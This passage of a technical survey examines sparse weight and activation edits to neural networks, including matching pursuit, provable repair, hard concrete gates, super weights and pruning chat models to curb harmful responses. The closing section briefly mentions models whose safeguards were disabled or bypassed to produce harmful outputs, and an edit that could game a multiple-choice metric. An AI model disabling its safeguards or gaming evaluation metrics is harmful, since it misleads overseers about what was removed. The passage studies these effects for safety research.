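*Orthogonal matching pursuit* chooses sites one at a time, taking the earlier choices into account. It starts with no sites and a list of the changes the edit should produce. At each step it adds the site whose effects best match the changes still missing, refits the strengths of all the chosen sites together, and recomputes what is missing. It stops when little is still missing or when it reaches the maximum number of sites.

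Suppose an edit should raise two target quantities by 2 and 1. One unit of change raises them by (1, 0) at site D, (0.96, 0.28) at site E and (0, 1) at site F. Each effect has length 1, so a site's score is the dot product of its effect with (2, 1). The scores are 2 for D, 2.2 for E and 1 for F.

The two highest-scoring sites are E and D, which have nearly the same effect. They can reach the target only if they partly cancel, with E at 3.57 and D at −1.43. Matching pursuit also starts with E, at a strength of 2.2, which leaves a remainder of (−0.11, 0.38). D now scores only 0.11 in absolute value and F scores 0.38, so matching pursuit adds F. Refitting then gives E a strength of 2.08 and F a strength of 0.42. Both edits produce exactly the requested change with two sites, but the L1 norm is 5 for the first and 2.5 for the second. Without the refit, E would stay at 2.2 and the first quantity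 would rise by 2.11 instead of 2.

Zhang adapts this procedure to activation edits under the name Driver-OMP. It first estimates, from gradients in the unedited model, how much each candidate site would move the output on every target prompt. Leaving out some normalising constants, it then looks for strengths δ that minimise

‖q − Gδ‖² + μ‖Pδ‖² + λ · energy(δ),

subject to caps on the number of sites and on the energy. Here q is the list of requested changes, G holds the predicted effects on the target prompts, and P holds the predicted effects on the preservation prompts. The weight μ sets how much predicted off-target change counts. Finally, the procedure runs the edit in the real model and accepts it only if the target error, the off-target change and the energy are all within limits set in advance.

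That last check is necessary because every entry in G describes the unedited model. Adding E changes how useful F is, but not F's predicted effect. Matching pursuit can therefore handle sites with overlapping effects, but it can still miss two components that back each other up, since both have entries near zero in G.

Matching pursuit also never drops a site it has added. In Zhao and Yu's simulation, the lasso first selected the irrelevant x₃, and matching pursuit would too. With variances of 1, x₃ scores about 3.3, ahead of 3 for x₂ and 2 for x₁, the two predictors that matter. If limited to two predictors, matching pursuit would finish with x₃ and x₂.

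An edit fitted this way can also work very well on a few prompts and badly on others. Zhang's second procedure, Coverage-Driver, counts a site's effect on a prompt only until that prompt has reached its requested change. After that, sites that affect the remaining prompts get higher scores.

### The smallest L1 edit as a linear program

Matching pursuit treats the effects of weight changes as linear, but they are only approximately linear. In a ReLU network, a weight helps determine both which neurons are active and what the active ones pass on. Changing a weight can switch neurons on or off, so the output does not always change linearly with the weight. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) alters the network to make these effects exactly linear.

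The method makes two copies of the network. The first copy never changes, and it determines which neurons are active on each input. The second copy computes the output using that pattern of active neurons. Before any edit, the pair gives the same outputs as the original network. If the editor changes the weights of one layer in the second copy, the output on any given input is an exact linear function of the change.

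A requirement such as "this image must score higher as a squirrel than as a sea lion" then becomes a linear inequality in δ. The smallest L1 edit is the solution to

minimise Σ tᵢ, subject to −tᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ tᵢ and Aδ ≤ b,

where Aδ ≤ b collects the requirements and each tᵢ ends up equal to |δᵢ|. This is a *linear program*, which standard software can solve exactly in polynomial time.

In their worked example, a small network gives −0.5 on one input and −1 on another. The repair must bring the first output to between −1 and −0.8 and the second to between −0.2 and 0. After a change to four weights, the outputs are

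−0.5 − 0.5δ₂ and −1 − 1.5δ₂ + 1.5δ₃ + δ₄.

The repair with the smallest L1 norm sets δ₂ = 0.6 and δ₃ ≈ 1.13 and leaves the other two weights unchanged. Either δ₃ or δ₄ could raise the second output, but δ₃ raises it more per unit (by 1.5), so using δ₄ as well would increase the norm.

The repaired outputs are exactly −0.8 and −0.2, the nearest values allowed. Smallest-change edits tend to stop at the limits of the editor's requirements, which leaves no margin for slightly different inputs. The editor can fix this by making the requirements stricter. These limits are also connected to sparsity, because a linear program of this kind always has an optimal solution with no more non-zero entries than requirements met exactly. The example has two non-zero entries and two such requirements.

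Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that a repair found this way meets every requirement and that no smaller change to the same layer does. If the program has no solution, no repair of that layer exists in the two-copy network. For ReLU networks, they extend the guarantee to infinite sets of inputs, such as every image on the line between a clear handwritten digit and a foggy version of it.

The guarantee limits the size of the edit but not its effect on other inputs. The researchers measured that effect separately as *drawdown*, the loss of accuracy on inputs unlike the ones they repaired. One test used SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, and 752 photographs, only 18.6% of which it had classified correctly. The best single-layer repair corrected all 752 and lowered accuracy on about 500 ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning all the weights until every photograph was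 classified correctly lowered it by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the batch size. The comparison somewhat favors repair, because the 5.3-point figure comes from the layer with the lowest drawdown.

A third method fine-tuned one layer, penalizing the L0 count and the largest single change, and stopped early. It caused no drawdown, but it classified at most 19.4% of the photographs correctly, so it had barely edited the model.

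The smallest-change repair did less well on foggy digits. With 100 lines of images to correct, it lost 2.4 or 5.9 points of accuracy on clear digits, depending on the layer. The better of two fine-tuning runs lost 3.2 points on clear digits and gained 60 points on new foggy digits, while the repairs gained 43 to 46. The other fine-tuning run lost 31.4 points on clear digits, so fine-tuning's poor results came in large part from its settings.

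We can't tell from these experiments whether L1 sparsity protected anything. The linear program can minimise either the L1 norm or the largest single change, and minimising the largest change tends to spread an edit over many weights. The repairs also changed one layer, while the main baseline changed all of them. The method is now mostly of historical interest for language models because it needs a variable for every weight in the layer, and a single MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small has about 2.4 million weights.

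### L1 masks, rounding and refitting

Gradient descent can handle far more parts than this. To train a mask with an L1 penalty, an editor solves

minimise L_target(θ₀ + m ⊙ δ) + λ Σ mᵢ, with 0 ≤ mᵢ ≤ 1,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and δ is the full edit (for zeroing weights, δ = −θ₀). After each training step, the editor clips any entry that has left the range. At the end, entries above some cut-off, often 0.5, become 1 and the rest become 0. The result depends on λ, the cut-off and the starting values.

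An entry stops moving when the benefit of raising it further equals λ, which is why the part in the earlier example ended up 70% ablated. Overlapping parts make the problem worse. Suppose two attention heads contribute equally to a behaviour, and removing that behaviour requires their entries to sum to 1. With a loss of ½(1 − m₁ − m₂)² and λ = 0.1, only the sum of the two entries matters, and the best sum is 0.9.

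The masks (0.9, 0) and (0.45, 0.45) therefore have the same penalised loss, and gradient descent from equal starting values ends at the second. Rounding at 0.5 ablates one head fully under the first mask and neither head under the second. If removing the behaviour took 1.2 ablations, the two entries would settle at 0.55 each. Rounding would then ablate both heads, producing a total effect of 2 instead of 1.1.

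After using the mask to choose the support, the editor can refit the strengths without the penalty, as described earlier. If one of the two heads is selected, refitting raises its strength from 0.9 to 1. Refitting requires strengths that can vary, so if each part can only be on or off, the editor has to test several cut-offs on the target behaviour instead. Refitting changes the edit, as rounding does, so the editor has to repeat any off-target tests afterwards.

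### Hard concrete gates

The hard concrete gates that Louizos and colleagues designed for training sparse networks from scratch reduce the need for rounding by making the mask entries random during training. For an edit, the gate zᵢ multiplies the change to part i instead of the weight itself. Each gate has one trainable number, log α, and a sample of the gate takes four steps:

1. Draw u at random between 0 and 1.
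2. Compute s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).
3. Stretch the result: s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ.
4. Clip it: z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

The sigmoid alone never reaches 0 or 1. Stretching it to a slightly wider range and then clipping the ends gives both values a real probability. The temperature β controls how strongly the samples cluster near the ends. In their experiments, Louizos and colleagues used β = 2/3, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1. (This γ has nothing to do with the one in the relaxed lasso.)

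For a gate with log α = 0, a draw of u = 0.1 gives s ≈ 0.036, which stretches to −0.057 and clips to 0. A draw of 0.5 gives a gate value of 0.5, and a draw of 0.9 stretches to 1.057 and clips to 1. For a fixed draw, the gate value z changes smoothly with log α wherever it isn't clipped, so gradients can pass through it.

The probability that a gate is not zero has a simple formula:

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(log α − β log(−γ/ζ)).

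With these constants, the second term adds about 1.60. A gate with log α = 0 is non-zero with probability sigmoid(1.60) ≈ 0.83, and one with log α = −4 is non-zero with probability sigmoid(−2.40) ≈ 0.08. The expected L0 count is the sum of these probabilities over all the gates, about 0.91 for these two. The penalty is λ times this sum. Unlike the true L0 count, the penalty changes smoothly, so training can reduce it. It also doesn't depend on the size of the change behind each gate, so it avoids the shrinkage that comes with L1.

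After training, the formula for the final gate leaves out the noise:

ẑ = min(1, max(0, sigmoid(log α)(ζ − γ) + γ)).

A gate with log α = −4 becomes exactly 0, but one with log α = 0 becomes 0.5. Gates with log α below about −2.4 end up fully off and those above about 2.4 fully on, but the gates in between keep fractional values, so some rounding may still be necessary. The final mask can also differ from the masks sampled during training. For example, a gate with log α = −2.4 is non-zero in 31% of training samples but is 0 in the finished edit.

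Gates that close early may have trouble reopening. When a sample clips to 0, log α gets no gradient from the target loss, while the penalty keeps pushing it down. At log α = −4, about 92% of samples clip to 0. Lowering β makes the samples closer to on/off switches, but it also makes more of them clip. The starting values and λ matter too, because a heavy penalty early in training can close gates before it is clear from the loss which ones are useful.

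### Differentiable masking

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, used these gates for activation edits. Their model was an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a hidden state forward. It had 1,300 hidden units. The edit replaces some of their values h with learned values b:

ĥ = (1 − m) ⊙ h + m ⊙ b.

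One task was to make the model prefer the wrong verb form, such as a singular verb after "doctors". The other was to switch the pronoun in sentences like "The economist … because he". Training minimised the ratio between the probability of the word the model originally preferred and the probability of the alternative. An edit succeeded when this ratio fell below 1.

To cap the number of edited units at k, the method solves

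max over λ, min over m and b: Σ ratio + λ · (expected L0 count − k).

λ rises while the mask is over budget, making the penalty heavier, and falls while the mask is under budget. This lets the editor choose a number of units directly instead of trying different values of λ. De Cao and colleagues also capped the expected number of entries strictly between 0 and 1, to keep the mask used in training close to the final one. After training, they set entries with an expected value above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0.

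They also measured off-target change as the KL divergence from the original model, averaged over token positions, and tried adding it to the loss as a penalty. They edited the hidden state either once, at the subject of the sentence, or at every step.

| Task | Edit applied | KL penalty | Success | Units | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number | Once | No | 88.0% | 5.0 | 0.034 |
| Verb number | Once | Yes | 88.8% | 5.0 | 0.032 |
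| Verb number | Every step | No | 99.8% | 3.3 | 0.208 |
| Verb number | Every step | Yes | 99.3% | 3.3 | 0.075 |
| Pronoun | Once | No | 98.6% | 7.0 | 0.011 |
| Pronoun | Once | Yes | 95.8% | 5.7 | 0.009 |
| Pronoun | Every step | No | 100% | 2.7 | 0.104 |
| Pronoun | Every step | Yes | 100% | 3.3 | 0.075 |

De Cao and colleagues concluded that the KL penalty made little difference, and took this as a sign that the units they found were specialised. The success rates and unit counts are consistent with that reading, but the verb edits at every step are not. For those edits, the penalty cut the KL by almost two thirds while the number of units stayed at 3.3, so an explicit preservation term reduced off-target change without extra sparsity. The edits at every step also touched fewer units than the single edits but moved the output much further, partly because they are applied repeatedly, which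 the unit count doesn't reflect.

The paper also claims that the units have no other discernible role, but its tests are too weak to support this. The sentences came from templates with small vocabularies, and the researchers did not compare their edits with random ones of the same size. The choice of units varied somewhat between runs. In 25 runs of the verb task with edits at every step, three units appeared every time. Two others appeared in 56% and 44% of runs, which suggests they may be substitutes for each other.

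The gates worked well as a search method, though. The researchers compared them with REINFORCE, which samples on/off masks and makes the successful ones more likely. At the same budget setting, the gates took half an hour to find edits with 4.3 units and 92.3% success, while REINFORCE took 3.6 hours to find edits with 6.0 units and 87.6% success.

### Hard concrete against top-k

Later evidence is less favourable to hard concrete. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*) trained language models at OpenAI with as few as 1 in 1,000 weights non-zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number kept over the first half of training. This top-k rule fixes the L0 count exactly. It also lets a zeroed weight return, because every weight still receives a gradient.

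In an appendix, Gao and colleagues compared this top-k rule with hard concrete gates on a toy language task. The gates often closed on every weight, which stopped the model from learning, so they changed the starting values and set a minimum for the sparsity penalty. Even then, the gates gave a slightly higher loss than top-k at every level of sparsity. They note that an earlier study of machine translation found much the same.

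This result may not carry over to edits. The models in that comparison had to learn everything through the few weights they kept, whereas an edit starts from a working model and changes one behaviour. The comparison also scored the methods on overall loss, which doesn't measure how well they change a target while leaving the rest alone. Finally, top-k keeps the largest entries, but size is a weaker guide to which entries matter in an edit. A big change to one weight can have little effect on the target, and, as in the ReLU example, rescaling a neuron can change the size of an entry without changing what the edit does.

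In another experiment, closer to editing, they searched trained models for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could perform a task, with everything else fixed at its average value. Their mask switched each neuron or channel fully on or off, and they replaced this hard step with a smooth curve when computing gradients. They also tried hard concrete gates but couldn't beat their own method. Selecting parts by first-order scores required much larger sets to reach the same loss. We would expect this if interactions between parts matter, although the search looks for parts that are enough to perform a task, and an edit needs parts that will alter the model's behavior on the task when changed.

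The step mask had its own problems. After training, Gao and colleagues searched again for the number of parts that just met their target loss, and it sometimes differed substantially from the number reached in training. The pruned models' probabilities were often badly calibrated, so the researchers rescaled the outputs, but they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. Tuning the method took 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task, and the early runs usually gave poor results.

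## Why a sparse edit might leave other abilities intact

Any of these methods can produce an edit with few non-zero entries. The argument that such an edit will spare other abilities has four premises:

1. The target behaviour depends on only a few parts of the model.
2. Other abilities depend little on those parts.
3. A small edit can change the model's other outputs only a little.
4. An edit with few degrees of freedom can't overfit its training examples in harmful ways.

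None of these follows from the definition of sparsity. Each can hold for one model and behaviour and fail for another.

### How concentrated a behaviour is

Researchers call the parts and connections that carry a behaviour its *circuit*. A circuit's size depends heavily on the model's training, as Gao and colleagues showed with their weight-sparse models. They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they used the search described earlier to find the smallest circuit that reached a given loss, both in the sparse models and in ordinary dense models with about the same overall loss. The circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller.

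The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the result to the end of the string. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuits, performance on the tasks fell sharply. The model therefore needs those nodes for the tasks, but we can't infer from this whether it also needs them for other abilities.

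The sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar capability. For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser also raised its loss. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, so anyone editing a model will usually have to work with a dense one.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, tried to concentrate behaviours in dense models that already exist. He represents a model as a graph of attention heads and MLPs, as Li and colleagues do. His graph of GPT-2 Small has 2,041 connections and theirs has 11,611, because he counts one connection from an earlier part to a whole attention layer where they count one to each of its 12 heads. His procedure repeats four steps:

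1. Rank the remaining connections by their estimated effect on the target behaviour.
2. Cut the lowest-ranked 30%. A cut connection carries the activation from a similar prompt with a different answer.
3. Train a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) until the cut-down model's output probabilities are close to the original's. An adapter of this kind adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, so it has few trainable numbers but changes nearly every weight in the matrix.
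4. Keep the result if accuracy on the behaviour stays within 5 points of its starting value and perplexity on a mixed set of prompts rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo the round and try a smaller cut.

He applied this to four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion weights. The condensed circuits were smaller than those from the best method that leaves the weights unchanged in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same search without the adapter gave circuits that were larger in 29 of 32 cases, by a factor of 7.4 on average, so the reduction came mainly from changing the weights. Circuits for repeating an earlier word pattern shrank by a factor of about 18, but those for completing Python documentation shrank by a factor of only 2.7.

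The behaviours depended on the condensed circuits. Removing the pattern-repeating circuit lowered median accuracy from 100% to 0%, while removing the same number of random connections lowered it only to 96%. The contrast was weaker for subject-verb agreement, where removing the circuit lowered accuracy from 74% to 22% and removing random connections lowered it to 62%.

Condensing one behaviour left the circuits for the other three about as large as before. Circuit size measures how concentrated those behaviours were, but not how well the model still performed them. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text that the procedure never used, perplexity rose by a median of 9%, nearly twice the rise the procedure allowed on its own test prompts. A preservation set can therefore understate damage elsewhere.

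Condensation is also a dense edit, because of the adapter. If an editor condenses a behaviour and then removes it by cutting five connections, the total change to the model is still dense, even though the cut is sparse. A fair test of preservation would have to compare the final model with the model before condensation.

An editor can't tell from a circuit's size, even when it is small, how many changes are necessary. Li and colleagues point out that circuit searches look for parts that are *sufficient* for a behaviour, whereas removing the behaviour requires cutting every path that can produce it. One cut is enough for a single chain, but any backup paths must be cut too. In Senthil Kumar's circuits, most connections were not individually necessary. The median share whose removal lowered accuracy by at least 5 points was between 2.5% and 15%, depending on the behaviour, although it was 100%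 in circuits with eight connections or fewer.

### Whether other abilities use the same parts

A behaviour can be concentrated in a few parts of a model that also contribute to other behaviours. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A leading hypothesis for why, called *superposition*, is that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in its activations. The overlaps cause little interference as long as few features are active at once.

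Suppose two neurons represent three features, with the directions

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

Later layers read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction, so a feature of strength 1 gives a reading of about 1. Zeroing the first neuron completely removes the feature at (1, 0), but it also turns (−0.5, 0.87) into (0, 0.87), which gives a reading of only about 0.75. The edit has an L0 count of 1, yet both of the other features lose a quarter of their strength. If each feature had its own neuron, the same edit would not affect the others.

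In a real model, which has thousands of neurons, any two directions can overlap much less, but each may overlap slightly with a great many others. Some direct evidence of shared neurons in language models comes from work by Yihong Liu and colleagues, cited in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026), on neurons that help models recall particular kinds of fact. Some of these neurons helped with several kinds, and switching off the neurons for one kind could affect recall of another.

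One way to reduce this problem is to edit smaller units. Li and colleagues cut connections instead of whole heads or MLPs, partly because a head with two functions may send its output to different places for each. The quotation-mark circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network, but ablating those components would disrupt all 41. Even in the weight-sparse models, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that were also used for other tasks, though to a much smaller extent than in dense models.

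Another option is to look for parts other than neurons or heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model (67 million weights) into sums of simple pieces. Each piece reads one direction in the activations and writes to another. The researchers trained the pieces so that, on any given input, the model needs only a few of them and still works when any combination of the rest is removed.

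They then edited one piece that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They changed the direction it writes to so that the model would predict "o" next, which gives a surprised face. Although this edits only one piece, it can change every weight in one matrix. The main difficulty was leaving colons and similar characters alone when they weren't part of an emoticon.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared this edit with low-rank adapters trained to make the same change, with a KL penalty on the surrounding text. An adapter trained on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the probability of "o" and off-target KL, both near the emoticons and across the dataset. Editing a single piece did better only across the dataset, and only when the adapter was trained on just 10 examples. Even that adapter did better on text near the emoticons. The test also favoured the edit, because the researchers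 chose emoticons after seeing that the model had pieces devoted to them, and they describe the example as cherry-picked.

The pieces are not fully separable either. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to ablate pieces that the method had classed as unimportant for the input. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after about 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. So parts that seem irrelevant to an ability can be essential to it in combination.

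### A single weight that can ruin a model

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report an extreme case of an ability depending on an edited part. They found that zeroing one particular weight in Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, left the model unable to write coherent text. For comparison, they kept that weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest others.

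| Weights zeroed in Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| The one "super weight" | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

The rise in perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211 corresponds to an extra 5.4 nats of loss per token. Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so the nearly harmless edit had a larger L1 norm as well as a much higher L0 count. An editor could not have identified the dangerous edit from either measure.

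The super weight is in the output matrix of an early MLP. It multiplies a value that is already large and produces an enormous activation, which the residual stream carries through all the later layers. Zeroing the weight shrinks that activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues restored the activation but left the weight at zero, average accuracy recovered only to about 50%, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways. Zeroing it shifts probability towards common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the edited model's first choice is "the", at 9%.

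Yu and colleagues found between one and six such weights in each of the models they list. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test on five models using the published locations, and perplexity rose enormously in all of them. In OLMo-7B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Anyone who tested the model only on ARC-Easy would have greatly underestimated the damage.

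They also zeroed the two largest weights they found in the same type of matrix in five other models, with no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that not all language models have super weights. But Yu and colleagues located super weights by looking for spikes in activations, and had already shown that most large weights can be removed without much harm. The five other models may have super weights that a search by size missed.

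Something similar happens with larger units. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each token passes through only a few of many MLPs, known as experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a very small set of experts whose removal significantly lowers output quality, especially in mathematical reasoning.

Super weights also complicate random controls. If a 7-billion-weight model has one super weight, a random edit to 1,000 weights has about a 1 in 7 million chance of including it, so even thousands of random edits would probably all look safe. A method that selects weights by their effect on the target could include it much more often, because this weight affects almost every output. This makes it more important to use the earlier safeguards of scoring weights on preservation data and running the edited model before accepting the edit.

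### How far a small edit can move other outputs

Some of the argument for small edits is mathematical. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the preservation loss for entry i of the edit. If the edit is small enough, the loss changes by approximately

Σ gᵢδᵢ.

Let G be the largest absolute value of any gᵢ. Each term is then at most G|δᵢ| in size, and adding them up gives

|Σ gᵢδᵢ| ≤ G · ‖δ‖₁.

If the edit has k non-zero entries and the largest of them has absolute size d, its L1 norm is at most k · d, so

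|Σ gᵢδᵢ| ≤ G · ‖δ‖₁ ≤ G · k · d.

For example, if no gradient entry exceeds 0.01 and an edit changes 100 weights by at most 0.05 each, the first-order change in loss is at most 0.05.

The L1 norm therefore limits off-target change to first order, if we know G. The L0 count alone gives no limit, because it doesn't cap d. G only has to cover the entries that the edit changes, so an editor who avoids sensitive entries can use a smaller G and make a larger edit for the same maximum damage.

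In the earlier example with three sites, the L0 solution changes site C by 2.5, and the L1 solution changes sites A and B by 1 each. Suppose that each unit of change at any site adds 0.1 to the preservation loss. The L0 edit then adds 0.25 and the L1 edit adds 0.20, so the edit with the smaller L1 norm does less damage.

If site C's sensitivity is only 0.02, the damage is 0.05 for the L0 edit and still 0.20 for the L1 edit. Both edits have the same counts and norms as before, so the damage also depends on where each edit is made. The two edits would do equal damage if site C's sensitivity were 0.08.

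An editor who knows the off-target sensitivity sᵢ of each site i can minimise Σ sᵢ|δᵢ|. With sensitivities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.02, this weighted L1 penalty selects site C. It also removes the earlier units problem, because redefining a unit of change rescales sᵢ to match.

### Why curvature usually matters more

The first-order estimate can be badly wrong for a well-trained model, because the preservation loss is already near a minimum and its gradients are close to zero. The second-order term from the earlier formula, ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ is the curvature of the preservation loss, is then usually larger. If a weight has a gradient of 0.001 and a curvature of 10, changing it by 0.1 gives a first-order term of 0.0001 and a second-order term of 0.05, which is 500 times larger.

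If the preservation loss is the KL divergence from the original model, its gradient is zero before the edit. KL can't be negative and is zero for the unedited model, so that model is at a minimum. A first-order estimate would therefore predict that no edit does any damage.

The L1 norm also limits the second-order term, which is at most ½M‖δ‖₁² if no entry of H is larger than M in absolute value. But for the same L1 norm, this term can be much smaller for a dense edit than for a sparse one. Suppose every weight has curvature h and the weights don't interact. Changing one weight by 1 adds ½h to the loss, while changing 100 weights by 0.01 each adds only 0.005h, a hundredth as much.

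This advantage depends on how the weights interact. If all 100 weights affect the loss through the same quantity, their effects accumulate and spreading the edit may not help. At a minimum of the loss, however, no small edit can lower the loss, so the second-order increase in loss is a convex function of the edit. Among all edits with a given L1 norm, the largest such increase is always reached by changing a single weight, if that weight is the worst choice. This is because a convex function over the diamond of allowed edits has its maximum at a corner, where only one weight changes.

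In the three-site example, equal curvature h at every site and no interactions would give the following costs.

| What the edit minimises | Edit (A, B, C) | Second-order cost |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | (0, 0, 2.5) | 3.13h |
| L1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1.00h |
| L2 | (0.76, 0.76, 0.61) | 0.76h |

The sparsest edit does about four times as much damage as the densest. It would do less damage than the L1 edit only if the curvature at site C were below about a third of the curvature at A and B.

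Differences in curvature between weights can be far larger than that. A weight in a simple layer multiplies an input x, so its gradient is proportional to x and its curvature to x². Subramanian and colleagues use this to explain why super weights are so sensitive, and cite measurements in which the largest activations were about 1,000 times the typical size. A weight that multiplies such an activation would have about a million times the usual curvature, so changing it by 0.001 would increase the loss as much as changing a typical weight by 1. Some editing methods look for low-curvature directions, and a later section compares them with sparse methods.

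All these estimates assume that the edit is small, but zeroing a large weight or ablating a whole head may not be a small change. Turning the estimates into a guarantee would require knowing the maximum curvature along the whole path from the original model to the edited one. The preservation loss is also an average, so its gradient can be near zero even when the edit has large effects of opposite sign on different prompts.

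### Whether few degrees of freedom prevent overfitting

The remaining premise is about how editors train an edit. Li and colleagues consider an objective of the form

L_train − α · L_behaviour,

which rewards low loss on ordinary text and high loss on a set of toxic examples. The two parts partly conflict, as noted earlier, because ordinary text includes some toxic passages. A model with enough freedom can satisfy both parts by memorising the listed examples and failing only on them, while it continues to predict other toxic text as well as before.

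Li and colleagues argue that memorizing examples is much harder for an edit that can only cut existing connections. A handful of cuts can't store a list of examples, so the edit has to remove something the examples have in common. The same limit should make it harder for the edit to fit accidental features of the preservation set.

A standard result in statistics supports part of this argument. Suppose an editor chooses among N possible edits using m independent examples, with a loss that lies between 0 and 1. With 95% probability, the expected loss on new examples exceeds the average loss on the training examples by no more than

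√((ln N + ln 20) / 2m),

whichever edit the editor chooses. There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to cut exactly 12 of the 11,611 connections in GPT-2 Small. With 10,000 examples, the gap is therefore at most about 0.07. If the editor could cut any number of connections, the limit would be about 0.63, which is too loose to be useful.

But this applies only to new examples from the same source as the training examples, so it doesn't cover an ability that the preservation set leaves out. It also assumes that the editor fixes the number of cuts in advance and that each connection is either on or off. Edits with adjustable strengths need a different calculation, since there are infinitely many of them.

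An edit to very few weights can still generalise badly. Subramanian and colleagues trained only 100 of OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion weights on ARC-Easy questions, choosing weights they classed as super weights. The training loss fell, but validation perplexity rose sharply and test accuracy dropped from 60.7% to 25.3%, about chance level. When they trained 4,096 random weights in the same type of matrix, about 40 times as many, test accuracy instead rose to 64.2%.

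This experiment has some weaknesses. The result for random weights comes from a single run. The paper describes the trained weights as the largest by magnitude in one place and as Yu and colleagues' super weights in another, but Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model. All the runs used the same learning rate, which may have been too high for such sensitive weights. In the largest run, with about 37,000 weights at and around these positions, even the training loss rose from 2 to 202. That looks more like unstable training than overfitting, and a lower learning rate might have prevented it.

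Li and colleagues also argue that ablation is unlikely to increase a model's knowledge, because it only reduces the information available to later parts of the model. But ablation can strengthen a behaviour that the ablated part was suppressing. Zeroing the super weight in Llama-7B made a comma about ten times more probable on average.

Restricting an edit doesn't help if the wrong change scores well on the target metric. Suppose an editor measures the removal of toxic output only by the loss on toxic text. Zeroing the super weight would probably score very well, because it makes the model worse at predicting all text. The preservation term rules this edit out. If the loss rises by 5.4 nats on both toxic and ordinary text, the objective above gets worse for any α below 1, including the 0.2 that Li and colleagues used.

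The preservation term could also fail to detect a narrower flaw in the metric. An editor might want to remove knowledge of dangerous chemistry and measure success by accuracy on multiple-choice questions. If a few attention heads match each answer to its letter, cutting them could reduce accuracy to chance but leave the model able to explain the chemistry in its own words. The loss on ordinary prose might hardly change, because prose rarely requires the model to choose a lettered answer. The edit would be sparse and would generalise to new multiple-choice questions, but it would have removed the ability to match answers to letters instead of the knowledge of chemistry.

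## Evidence from zeroing a few individual weights

The simplest sparse edit sets a few individual weights to zero. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used such edits to make chat models worse at producing harmful responses, then tested what else the models had lost. Their method, Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), computes the first-order scores described earlier once on the target behaviour and once on a preservation set.

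### How B-TAP chooses weights

An editor using B-TAP takes four steps:

1. Collect examples of the target behaviour, each a prompt with a response the model should stop giving. For every weight, multiply the weight by the gradient of the loss on those responses and average over the examples. A negative score means that zeroing the weight should make the responses less likely.
2. Compute the same product on a preservation set of ordinary prompts and responses, but ignore its sign, since a large change in either direction could do damage.
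3. Take the fraction q of weights with the most negative target scores, and drop any that are also in the top fraction p on the preservation set.
4. Set the remaining weights to zero, all at once.

Zeroing a few individual weights is an edit under an L0 budget in which each chosen weight θ changes by exactly −θ. There is no L1 shrinkage because there is no L1 term.

The exclusion in step 3 probably removes many weights. Orgad and colleagues report zeroing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion, but their q for the 8-billion-weight Llama model was 0.004%. If the reported range holds for that model, most of the weights that mattered most for harmful responses also mattered for ordinary ones. This is plausible because harmful responses are also fluent English. Any claim that harmful responses are separable therefore applies to the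 weights left after this exclusion.

### What the harmful-response edit cost

Orgad and colleagues edited the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Their target examples were 412 harmful requests with responses from a copy of each model whose safeguards they had disabled. The preservation set was 412 ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset, excluding safety-related ones. They chose p and q on separate requests to get a low harmfulness score with as little loss as possible on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how willing the model is to help and how specific its answer is.

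The edit weakened the target behaviour but didn't always remove it. In one test with safeguards bypassed, Llama's score fell from 0.55 to 0.04. In a harder test it fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and Qwen-32B still scored 0.46 after its edit. Further training could restore much of the behaviour.

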